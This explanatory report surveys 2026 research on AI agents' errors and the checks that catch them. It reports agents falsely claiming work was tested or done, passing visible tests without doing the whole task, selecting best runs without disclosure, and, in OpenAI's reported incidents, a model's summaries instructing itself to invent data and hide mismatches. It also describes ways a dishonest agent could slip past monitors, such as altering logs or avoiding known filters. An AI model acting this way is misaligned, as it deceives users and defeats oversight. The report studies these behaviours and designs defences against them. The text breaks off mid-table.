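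Agents increasingly write the tests as well as the code. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave six agents detailed specifications of 165 programs and asked for a full set of tests. They then ran the tests on an average of 74 mutants per program, each breaking one requirement.

| Agent | Tests that pass on correct code | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% |
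| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% |

The agents seldom misunderstood the specification. When the same models wrote the programs, the best results passed more than 90% of the original tests. But the tests they wrote tried too few cases. For example, one program had to accept several file names at once, and a mutant ignored the second. Opus's test caught the fault because it supplied two names, but Sol's supplied only one and missed it. The researchers had refined the mutants to make most of them fail only one of the original tests, so these scores probably understate how well the agents' tests would catch cruder faults.

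Better prompts may not help much. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compared four prompts and ten model configurations. It found that the choice of model affected mutation scores about 3.9 times as much as the prompt did, but accounted for only about 2% of the variation in them.

### When wrong code passes the tests

When tests are weak, reviewers have more errors to catch. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 90 agent-written repairs to Django, a tool for building websites. All the repairs had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong, judged by stricter tests and a manual check. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every repair at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before answering. They could run the code and write their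 own tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong repairs accepted, low effort | Wrong repairs accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong repairs and 9% of the correct ones. Most rejections of wrong repairs named the actual defect. The miss rates may overstate the reviewers' errors, because for 32 of the 55 wrong repairs, the original request may not have asked for the behaviour that the stricter test checks, just as a request to "add a discount for large orders" would not specify whether an order of exactly 100 euros qualifies.

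The agents that wrote these repairs were not trying to deceive anyone. AI control researchers, who study how to use AI systems safely even if those systems might work against their operators, also test deliberate sabotage of code. Shen and colleagues cite a related experiment in which an AI judge was only 55.4% accurate at detecting deliberately harmful security patches.

### Invented packages and false test reports

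An agent can also make up parts of its work. Programs often rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from a public registry, and models sometimes name packages that do not exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) checked the package names in 199,840 answers from five models against the live registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that did not exist.

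A lookup usually exposes an invented package, as it does an invented DOI, and requires no understanding of the code. It can also raise false alarms, because the name a program uses for a package sometimes differs from its name in the registry. In an earlier version of the study, 26 of the 127 names that all five models had supposedly invented were correct in the code but differed from the registry name.

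More seriously, an invented name may match a real package that has nothing to do with the task. Someone can register the name later, sometimes for malicious purposes. About 1% of the invented names in Churilov's study were registered within six months. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the invented names already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages. A checker therefore has to confirm both that the package exists and that it is the right one.

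Agents also make false claims about their own testing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written for real users and found that 37.2% contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the work. Complete invention seems to be uncommon. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what real work had achieved, 6.2% misreported the result of a check, and 3.8% misreported what the agent had done or when. One agent passed 225 tests, but then sent the finished code to the wrong place and reported "Done". Rerunning the tests would not have exposed the false claim, because the code had really passed them.

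A log of the agent's actions can serve as a reference for checking its report. The same researchers built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the log, guided by a list of common kinds of false claim. It caught 87.0% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the sound ones. When the same model had the log but only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7% and wrongly flagged 4.2%. Checking against the log works only if the log is complete and the agent cannot alter it.

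Logs also show when an agent claims to have tested code that it never ran. In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on two test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In that part of the study, all nine unsupported reports were claims that the work was complete, and none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion contradicted the log.

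The hardest fabrication to catch is code that passes every test the agent can see but doesn't do the whole task. *SpecBench* (2026) looks for this with hidden tests that combine features the visible tests check separately. On 30 tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system, the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

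*SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of how much agents aim to pass the tests instead of doing the task. But honest mistakes can also cause features that work separately to fail together, and larger programs create more opportunities for such mistakes. *DecepEval* (2026) distinguishes errors from deception more carefully. If an agent saw only passing tests and reported them accurately, a later failure on hidden tests counts as an error. The judge can call it deception only with evidence from the log that the agent knew about a failure, unfinished work or a skipped check and reported otherwise.

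## Errors AI agents introduce or invent while working

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, which Microsoft researchers published in April 2026, measures the damage models do by accident while editing. Planted errors can't show this, because they only test what a reviewer can find. The paper's test, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and weaving. Each set comes with 5 to 10 editing tasks.

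### One round trip with a ledger

Grading an agent's edits normally requires a correct answer for every task. DELEGATE-52 avoids the need to write these answers by pairing each instruction with one that undoes it. A model that carries out both perfectly returns the original document, so the original serves as the answer key.

One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model's first instruction is to split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category. Its second is to merge those files back into one, in date order.

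Suppose the ledger has 100 entries. While splitting it, the model copies 1,480 as 14,800 in the travel file and leaves out two entries for supplies. The merge adds no new errors but preserves these, so the final ledger has 98 entries, one of which is wrong. If the score is the share of entries that come back intact, the round trip scores 97 out of 100.

The test compares only the first and last versions, so it doesn't show which step caused an error. It can also miss errors that the second step undoes. For example, if the model had put a meal in the travel file without changing the text of the entry, the merge would have returned the entry to its proper place.

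Each of the 19 models made ten round trips (20 interactions) per document, rotating through the available tasks. Every interaction was a new session, and nobody corrected the file between sessions. The models also received several related documents that the tasks didn't require, as an agent working in a company's folders might.

### Large losses in a few steps

A score of 100 means the document came back with its content intact. The table shows five of the models. A large failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

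| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a large failure | Share of loss from large failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 68.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% | 95.7% |

The three best models lost 19.1, 26.9 and 28.5 points, an average of about 25, while the average loss across all 19 models was about 50. The researchers describe the 25-point loss as a quarter of the document's content, but the score also reflects how important each part is, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the words or figures were wrong.

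Large failures account for more than 80% of the loss in every model, and they are concentrated in some runs. Gemini lost an average of 19.2 points per run to large failures, but only 38.1% of its runs had any. Those runs must have lost an average of about 50 points each to large failures, while the others lost little. A few clean results from an agent are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be clean.

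The score can drop sharply because of one changed quantity or the loss of a whole section, so the results can't show how many of these failures were small, local edits.

Longer documents ended up in worse condition. In a separate test on five kinds of document, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 interactions with files of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 with files of about 10,000. Varying the tasks also lowered the score. GPT 5.4 finished at 87.1 when it repeated one task and its reverse ten times, and at 66.9 when it rotated through different tasks on the same documents.

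The four GPT models that the researchers tested with software tools did worse than they had without them, by 6 points on average. The tools ought to have helped, because a program that moves a ledger entry copies every digit exactly, while a model that rewrites the file has to generate each digit again. GPT 5.4 made 45% of its edits using only code and 49% only by writing out files itself. GPT 4.1 used only code for 10% of its edits.

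Models preserved Python code much better than other documents. Python was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models still scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini reached that level in 11 fields.

### Missing entries and wrong ones

The researchers divided the loss into deletion and corruption by counting the elements of each document, such as the entries in a ledger. In the example above, the score fell by 3 points and 2 of the 100 entries were missing, so deletion accounts for 2 points and corruption for the other 1.

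Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss for the weak models GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. As models improve, their remaining errors seem to be wrong content more often than missing content.

A user can notice a large deletion without reading closely, because the file is shorter or a list has dropped from 100 entries to 80. If an agent changes 1,480 to 14,800 in a ledger, the number of entries stays the same and the line still looks normal. To catch the error, the user has to compare the amounts with the old file or know roughly what the amount should be. The researchers who offer this explanation did not test it on users. It also applies mainly to large deletions. One missing entry in 100 barely changes the length, and reviewers of research papers have missed single deleted sentences.

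"Corruption" is also a broad category. If the model deletes an entry and replaces it with an invented one, the count doesn't change, so the error is classed as corruption. In a second analysis, the researchers labelled individual failures, and their corruption group included broken syntax, duplicated content and cases where the model skipped the reverse instruction. A user would notice many of these. By those labels, deletion accounted for 28% of Claude 4.6 Opus's failures and 43% of GPT 4o's, a much smaller difference than in the counts. Both results could be right if GPT 4o's deletions were fewer than its other errors but removed more content.

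### A comparison program for each kind of document

An ordinary text comparison would have treated harmless changes as damage. In a recipe, rewriting 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't change the amount, and the order of the ingredients may not matter. Changing 200 g to 800 g, however, ruins the dish by altering one character.

The researchers therefore wrote a program for each of the 52 fields. The recipe program extracts the steps, the tips, and the ingredients with their quantities and units. It compares the two versions, giving 40% of the weight to ingredients, 40% to steps and 20% to tips. To check that each program was sensitive enough, they removed parts of a document and required the score to fall at least in proportion. For example, removing 10 of 100 entries had to lower the score to 90 or less.

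They then compared these scores with general-purpose measures on 9,851 edited documents, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the documents in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. GPT 5.4, acting as a judge and shown both versions of each document, reached 0.63. Among the roughly 4,600 documents whose length had changed by no more than 20%, its correlation fell to 0.47, while simpler measures based on shared characters or word sequences reached about 0.40.

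Some of GPT 5.4's apparent success therefore came from documents that were obviously too short or too long, although excluding them also narrows the range of scores, which tends to lower a correlation. Like the models that gave a passage with one negated sentence a similarity score above 90, the judge tended to rate damaged documents too highly. However, this comparison treats the 52 programs as the standard. The low correlations mean that the measures disagree, and there are no human ratings to establish which was right in each case.

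### How far the results apply

Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026 after wide discussion of the original paper, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that was not meant to measure whether models complete tasks or satisfy users. Few users would ask an agent to split a ledger and merge it again ten times with nobody looking at the file. The researchers add that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised tools, which their basic set-up lacked. That is plausible, but the notes include no measurements of how much such systems help.

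Models released since the study may lose much less. The newest model it tested dates from March 2026, and scores had risen quickly until then, from 14.7 for a November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4 sixteen months later.

All the errors in DELEGATE-52 were also accidental, so the results are only weak evidence about an agent that alters documents deliberately.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

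When an agent writes a new document, there is no earlier version to compare it with. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to carry out computational research and write it up. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, supplied 15 open problems, and each agent attempted all of them, producing 135 papers. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then compared every paper with the agent's code and logs.

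The judge failed 114 of the papers on integrity, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. Producing the papers took 1,943 hours. Evaluating them took 63 hours, or about 28 minutes per paper, and that speed depended on having the complete files.

Lee and colleagues restarted the agents up to five times to review and improve their submissions. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that 58 of the agents' 64 self-assessments were too lenient.

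Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond fabrication* that the papers they assessed failed 469 of 2,376 integrity criteria, or about 20%. A paper had to meet every criterion to pass, so one that failed wasn't necessarily invented. The most common failures were mismatches between the paper and the code. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions of an experiment that the agent had run nine times. Either could count as work never done, since 80 rounds and one repetition did not happen, but the rest of each experiment was real.

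Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 211 reported results from 18 papers by hand to find out where the false numbers came from. They traced 158 to the right source. Forty-seven of the other 53 were real values from the agent's files used in the wrong place, such as a result from a different experiment or the competing method, or a standard deviation reported as an average. Only six had no source in the files. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that misplaced values make up 81% of unsupported numbers. The six without a source may not have been invented either, because an agent can calculate a value without saving it.

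Most of the false numbers in these papers were therefore closer to local edits than to wholesale fabrication. They were also harder for an AI checker to catch than the fabricated ones. Claude Opus 5.5, which saw each claim next to the three closest matches from the agent's files, accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced values and none of the six without a source. Six is too few for a reliable rate, but the difference makes sense because a misplaced value has a genuine match, and the checker has to notice that the match describes something else.

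Searching the agents' files for the number alone is almost useless, since it accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported values. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also searched for numbers they had deliberately made slightly wrong, and about 88% of those matched something because the files contain so many figures. An invented result would often pass for the same reason.

A program that also compares the words around the number with the labels in the file gave better results. For example, one paper reported a result of 0.1000, a value that appears 24 times in the agent's files. The closest match was a setting the agent had chosen before the experiment, so the program did not confirm the claim. It confirmed 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those 85 were right. But most of the claims it left unconfirmed were also correct, so a person would still have to check them.

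A report can also mislead when every number in it is correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. An expert found this by reading the agents' transcripts. Without the rule-breaking selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

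### Invented data and references

Some agents have left written evidence that they intended to fabricate. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents of concerning behaviour, one of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol during its training. When an agent reaches the limit of how much text it can handle at once, it writes a summary so that a fresh instance of the model can continue the task. According to Global Market News' *OpenAI Model Told Itself It Was ‘Freed’ From Human Control* (2026), one of these summaries contained an instruction to invent missing historical data without disclosing it, and another contained a reminder to hide mismatches between versions of the source material.

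The summaries are evidence of intent, which false data alone can't provide, but a monitor that read only the finished work would have missed them. The date of the disclosure doesn't show how long the instructions had gone unnoticed. All six incidents took place in training or evaluation, not in work for customers.

Fabrications in published work can last for months. According to Sherman (2026), in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, the consulting firm KPMG released a report on AI agents in October 2025 and later withdrew it. GPTZero, a company that makes AI detectors, had found invented material and mangled citations in it. Moon (2026), in *A report on the benefits of AI*, covered the investigation on 13 June 2026, about eight months after KPMG released the report. Anyone could have looked up the references on the first day, so the delay reflects when somebody checked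 more than how hard the check was. It isn't clear whether an agent or an ordinary chatbot produced the false material.

### Why cases don't give a rate

Neither case shows how often agents invent things. OpenAI warns against treating its six incidents as evidence of frequency, and calculating a rate would require knowing how many training runs it examined, including those where it found nothing. The KPMG report was noticed because a company with an interest in finding AI errors examined it, and nobody knows how many similar reports have gone unnoticed.

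Published cases also over-represent fabrications that leave evidence. Anyone can check whether a cited work exists, and an agent's summary may contain the instruction to deceive. If an agent invents survey answers and nobody keeps a log, there may be no evidence to find.

*Into the Unknown* reports a total of 135 papers, but its failure rate applies to difficult research problems and depends on which model marks the papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 mark 30 of the papers again using the same criteria. GPT-6 Astra had failed 24 of the 30 on integrity, and Claude failed 18.

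## Which checks on an agent's work catch small edits

The expense ledger, in which an agent changed 1,480 to 14,800, and the invented quarterly report can serve as test cases for the checks a company might run on an agent's work. Measurements from speech, clinical trials and data entry show how well some of these checks would perform. For the others, we can only infer this from how they work.

### Scoring the finished work

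The check that takes the least work gives the whole file one suspicion score. If that score is an average over rows, one false row in 200 hardly changes it. Using the highest row score instead helps only if the false row stands out. This check may also miss the fabricated report, even though the report is false throughout. A detector of machine-written prose doesn't help, because the company asked an agent to write the report and an honest one would look just as machine-written. The score has to respond to false content, and it may not do so when the invention is consistent.

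Scoring each row separately could identify the altered one, but a check that wrongly flags 1% of genuine rows would raise about two false alarms in this ledger and at most one true alarm.

Some evidence on how much detail a blind check needs comes from medical journals. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) examined 526 clinical trials for duplicated data, impossible values and wrong calculations. Carlisle found false data in 67 of the 153 trials (44%) with a spreadsheet of individual patient data, but in only 6 of the 373 (2%) without one. A paper typically reports five measurements taken before treatment, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells.

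Part of that gap could come from selection, because the journal at first requested spreadsheets only for suspicious trials. From 2019 it requested them routinely from the countries that submitted most, and Carlisle found false data in 59 of the 137 spreadsheets from that period (43%). Among trials from mainland China, 8 of 47 had spreadsheets before the change, and Carlisle found false data in 4 of them. Afterwards, 48 of 49 had spreadsheets, and Carlisle found false data in 23. These are one editor's judgements, and there is no answer key to check them against, so the miss and false-alarm rates are unknown.

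Carlisle could rarely tell whether a single value was true, but found evidence in patterns, such as 32 reported rates whose numerators were all even, or blocks of copied rows that became visible only after sorting patients by age, height and weight. In one case Carlisle overlooked repeated sequences until the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then explained that a medical student had made up the data. Asking for detailed records therefore helps mainly against large-scale invention, because the altered ledger row forms no pattern. An agent asked for the sales behind its report would have to invent thousands of transactions, although it could avoid copied blocks more easily than a student typing numbers by hand.

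Details are also easier to get early. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, 2024) found that identifying problematic trials frequently depends on individual patient data, which is often unavailable after publication.

### Comparing with a protected original

If the company kept a protected copy of the old ledger, comparing it with the new one will show the false amount as one of 231 differences, and someone then has to judge which of them matter. The invented report has no original to compare it with, and last quarter's report doesn't help because its figures should be different.

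The judgement is harder than it sounds, because harmful edits are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 edits in a month and one is harmful. A reviewer, human or AI, catches 90% of harmful edits and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

- Real alarms: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 on average
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = about 100
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.9 / 100.9 = 0.9%

At five minutes per alarm, someone would spend more than eight hours looking for one bad edit, with a one in ten chance that it isn't among the alarms. Raising the catch rate to 100% would hardly help, since only 1 alarm in 101 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about one harmless edit in 11,000. Few of the measured checks come near that rate. One of the better ones, a detector that compared coding agents' reports with their logs, wrongly flagged 2.2% of sound claims.

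A company can reduce reviewers' work by limiting what the agent may change. The ledger task concerned dates and spelling, so the agent had no reason to change an amount. If the agent has to submit its edits to a program that applies them, the program can reject any edit to the amounts column. This would keep the false 14,800 out of the file without a reviewer having to spot it.

The same program can approve some edits without a reviewer. It can check that the old and new versions of a date mean the same day, which would also catch an agent changing 3 March to 8 March while reformatting it. Suppose simple rules like this approve 9,800 harmless edits out of the 10,000. The reviewer then sees only the remaining 200 and raises about two false alarms instead of 100, so nearly a third of the alarms are real.

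This reasoning rests on arithmetic and design rather than a measured result, and restricting edits has drawbacks. An agent will sometimes find an amount that is wrong, so it needs a way to propose corrections, which need careful review. A dishonest agent would also concentrate on the fields it can still edit. For example, changing "client dinner" to "staff dinner" might change the row's tax treatment but look like tidying. Restricting edits doesn't help with the report, because the agent's task there is to write new text. Instead, the company could have a program insert the revenue and margins directly from the accounts and have the agent write only the commentary.

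### Hashes and signatures

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code calculated from a file's contents. A checker can find out whether a file has changed by comparing hashes instead of comparing the file line by line. SHA-256, one of the methods in the *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015) from NIST, the US standards agency, produces 256 bits however long the file is.

Dividing an amount by 97 and keeping the remainder illustrates the idea, though it is a much weaker check. The true 1,480 leaves 25 and the false 14,800 leaves 56, so anyone who wrote down the 25 can tell that the amount has changed. But 1,577 also leaves 25, so a forger could easily pick an amount that passes. NIST says that with a secure hash, finding two different messages with the same code is computationally infeasible, and any change to a message will very probably change the code.

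A hash of the whole ledger changes whether the agent alters one digit or rewrites every row, and it doesn't show which happened. It also changes after an honest edit, such as reformatting a date. To avoid such false alarms, the company can hash only the amounts, which should stay the same. Hashing each row's amount separately also shows which one changed. The company has to store the hashes where the agent can't replace them. Hashes can't detect the invented report, because it has no earlier version to compare against.

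A *digital signature* also identifies the signer. The signer combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. If only the accounts department has the secret key, an agent can alter a signed ledger but can't produce a valid signature for the altered version. The signature doesn't protect against this if the department signs the agent's files without checking them.

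### Signed edit histories

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard that extends signatures to a file's history. The record attached to a file is called a Content Credential.

1. The software that makes or edits the file writes *assertions*, which are statements about it. C2PA (2025) requires one that lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and one that contains a hash tying the record to the file.
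2. The software lists the assertions in a *claim* and signs the claim.
3. When another program edits the file, it adds a new signed record and can name the earlier version as a *parent ingredient*. Other ingredients may include material that the file incorporates, or the prompt given to an AI system.
4. A reader's software checks that the hash matches, that the signature is valid and that the signer's certificate traces back to a list of trusted issuers.

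Suppose the accounting program signs the original ledger and the agent's editing program signs the new one. The history correctly records that the second ledger is an edited version of the first, and every check passes even though one amount in the new ledger is false. The record still helps a reviewer confirm that a stored copy is the right original to compare against. The invented report also passes, with a record of which program created it and when. A reviewer might notice that it lists no sales data among its ingredients, but that would not count as an error under the standard.

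A valid signature shows where a file came from and that it hasn't changed since it was signed, but the contents may still be false. C2PA says its credentials show only whether provenance information is well formed, untampered with and from a trusted signer, not whether it is true.

The history can also be too coarse to show a small edit. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends creating records as infrequently as possible, because each signature takes time and may require online services. All 231 changes to the ledger could therefore appear as a single "edited" entry. Version 2.3 of the standard adds support for plain text documents and more specific descriptions of edits, such as resizing, markup and redaction.

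A file can lose its record, for instance when a program strips out its metadata. The standard allows a reader to look up the lost record by a *fingerprint*, which C2PA defines as properties that identify the content or near duplicates of it. Unlike an exact hash, a fingerprint can still match after a small edit. A scan of the altered ledger is a near duplicate of the original scan, so their fingerprints would probably match and the fingerprint check would miss the one-digit edit. But the match could lead the reader to the original's record, where the exact hash would expose the change.

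### A recording that carries its own copy

A publisher can also hide a reference inside the material before anyone edits it. Özer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hide a compressed copy of a speech recording in the recording itself (*A Training-Free Proactive Defense Against Partial Speech Manipulation via Self-Embedding Steganography*).

1. A speech codec compresses the recording to about 980 bits per second.
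2. The recording has 16,000 samples per second, each a number giving the height of the sound wave. The program replaces the last binary digit of every sample, a change too small to hear, with bits of the compressed copy. With a 64-bit marker at the start of each copy, there is room for about 15 copies.
3. An editor who replaces a word destroys the hidden bits in that stretch but leaves most of the copies intact. In a 4.5-second recording, one copy takes up about 0.28 seconds, so a 0.3-second word damages two or three of them.
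4. The checker reads all the copies and takes a majority vote on each bit, which restores the compressed original.
5. The checker turns that back into speech, aligns it with the recording it received and measures how much the two differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the checker flags the recording.

In tests, the vote restored every bit correctly, but the EER was still 8.9% to 10.0% when one word had changed and 4.4% to 5.1% when two had. The errors come from comparing the recording with its hidden copy. The copy is rebuilt from so few bits that it differs even from an untouched recording, and a very short edit adds little to that difference. The EER was above 20% for swapped words shorter than 0.1 seconds and fell below 10% only for those longer than 0.3 seconds. Because the score is an average over the recording, unchanged speech can dilute the effect of a small edit, as it can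 in a blind detector's score.

Three blind detectors had EERs between 42% and 50% on the same kinds of edit, but this comparison overstates the hidden copy's advantage. Two of the three were designed for video with sound and were given only the sound, and Özer and colleagues averaged all three detectors' scores over the whole recording.

In *Combining Self-Embedding Audio Watermarking with Ultra-Low-Bitrate Neural Codecs*, Özer, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more kinds of edit and two more codecs. They also tried hiding a hash of each short segment instead of a compressed copy. The table gives EERs for whole recordings.

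| Hidden content | Word replaced with real speech | Word replaced with synthetic speech | Word deleted | Word inserted, same speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy made by SemantiCodec | 8.4% | 9.8% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| Copy made by SNAC | 8.6% | 10.7% | 18.6% | 18.5% |
| Copy made by TAAE | 28.4% | 29.1% | 36.2% | 33.5% |
| Hash of each segment | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

Hidden hashes detect edits much better than a hidden copy does, and they also located them almost perfectly. A hidden copy, however, reveals what the speaker originally said. A publisher who wants both benefits might hide the two together, since the hashes would need only part of the space. TAAE did worst because it rebuilds natural-sounding speech that follows the original less closely, which raises the mismatch on genuine recordings.

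All these figures come from uncompressed files with no added noise. Ordinary compression would probably destroy information stored in the last digit of each sample. The *VeriOrigin* watermark for document images had a similar weakness.

*Cross-Modal Watermarking for Authentic Audio Recovery and Tamper Localization* (2025) describes a method that hides a copy of a video's original sound in the picture, where an edit to the soundtrack alone can't damage it. The method's average precision for locating altered speech was 87.2 out of 100 when it compared the raw sound signals and 98.3 when it compared features less sensitive to small recovery errors.

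Embedded marks are weaker against fabrication. An invented recording has no hidden copy, but its absence is suspicious only if every genuine recording from the same source has one. An agent that can run the embedding program could also mark its own invention, or edit a genuine recording and mark it again. A signature made with a key the agent doesn't have would make both detectable. The ledger is a text file with no inaudible digits to overwrite, so it would need stored hashes of its amounts instead.

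### Recomputing from source records

A checker who re-enters every amount from the receipts will find 1,480 where the agent's ledger has 14,800. The same check works on the invented report, because the sales system will show either different revenue or no sales for that quarter. This is the most direct check here for both problems, but it works only if the records survive and the agent can't edit them. Checking the ledger this way takes about as much work as the original task, while checking the revenue figure may take one database query.

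Research on data entry has measured a version of this check called double entry, in which people type the data twice and a program lists the mismatches. *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) tested it against checking by eye, reading aloud alone and reading aloud with a partner. The researchers planted errors while entering 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Double entry was substantially more accurate than the other methods, though slower than reading aloud alone. The researchers suggest it would improve further if people concentrated on matching the original sheets instead of making the two entries match each other. This matters with an untrusted agent, because two versions can agree and both be wrong.

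Recomputation introduces errors of its own. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. The error rate was 0.29% for data entered once and 0.14% for data entered twice, although the two rates come largely from different studies. At the single-entry rate, a checker who re-enters the ledger's 1,000 cells will introduce about three errors, while the ledger contains one false amount. The rate was 6.57% for data extracted from medical records. A checker who has to interpret emails and contracts should expect many more false mismatches than one who copies numbers from receipts.

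### Auditing a random sample

Auditors rarely have time to recheck everything, so they examine a sample closely. If the sample is random, they will soon discover an invented report but will probably miss a single false row in a ledger.

Auditors improve on these odds by checking some items individually instead of sampling them. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, they do this for any item where the risk of sampling isn't justified, such as one whose error could exceed the *tolerable misstatement*, the largest total error they can accept. If that limit is 5,000, the auditor checks every row above 5,000 and finds the false 14,800. An agent that changed a true 14,800 to 1,480 would be less likely to be caught, because the row would drop below the limit and into the group that the auditor only samples.

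Sampling the ledger also can't reveal a row that the agent deleted. The PCAOB's remedy is to sample from a source that still includes the missing items. Here the auditor would sample receipts and look for each one in the ledger.

Auditors normally scale up the errors they find. In the standard's example, an auditor who finds $3,000 of overstatement in one-twentieth of the items estimates $60,000 overall. This works for errors spread through the accounts, but not for a single edit. If the 10 sampled rows include the false one, its excess of 13,320 is scaled up to 266,400. Otherwise, the estimate is zero.

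Random audits work better against an agent that makes small edits repeatedly. Suppose the agent alters one row in every ledger, and an auditor fully checks one ledger in 20, chosen at random. After 59 ledgers, the auditor has a 95% chance of having caught at least one edit. The PCAOB expects auditors who discover fraud to consider its wider implications, so one confirmed case could lead them to recheck the rest.

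A targeted search can find more errors than a random one for the same effort. In *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact*, a filter on patients' ages found 11 mistakes in 416 records, while random selection found 1 in 800. A filter on age at marriage produced many false positives. An agent that knows the filters can avoid them, which is a reason to keep some random checks.

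### Combining checks

Two checks are much better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose each catches 90% of harmful edits and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, as in the earlier calculation with 10,000 edits. The table shows the results when their errors are independent and when their errors have a correlation of 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

| Rule | Independent: harmful edit caught | Independent: false alarms | Correlated: harmful edit caught | Correlated: false alarms |
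|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either check flags | 99% | 199 | 95% | 160 |
| Alarm only if both flag | 81% | 1 | 85% | 40 |

If two independent checks must agree to raise an alarm, nearly half the alarms are real. That share falls to only about 2% when the checks are correlated, because the second check often repeats the first one's false alarms.

The 0.39 comes from AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

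k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the nine judges are worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Neither study used planted edits, and some of the "errors" in Kohli's test are on questions where people also disagree. The errors of monitors checking an agent's work could therefore be more or less correlated than these studies suggest. Litvak's test with planted errors is more encouraging, because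 the AI reviewers often missed different errors from one another.

Checks that rely on different evidence should have less correlated errors than several models reading the same file. A rule that blocks changes to amounts, a comparison with receipts and a model's reading of the descriptions would each fail for a different reason. This is an inference, and it holds only if the agent can't defeat all the checks at once. If the receipts, the old ledger and the stored hashes are in one folder that the agent can edit, it can alter all three, and removing its write access to that folder would protect them all.

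Repeating a check may be enough to catch accidental errors. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* describes double entry as superior to other methods, whether one person enters the data twice or two people enter it once each, presumably because people seldom make the same mistake twice. But an agent that deliberately changes an amount can enter the same false amount both times.

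The table sets out how each check would do on the two test cases.

| Check | What it needs | Altered ledger row | Invented report | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the whole item | Only the item | Usually misses it | May catch it, unless the invention is consistent | Measured in speech and images, inferred here |
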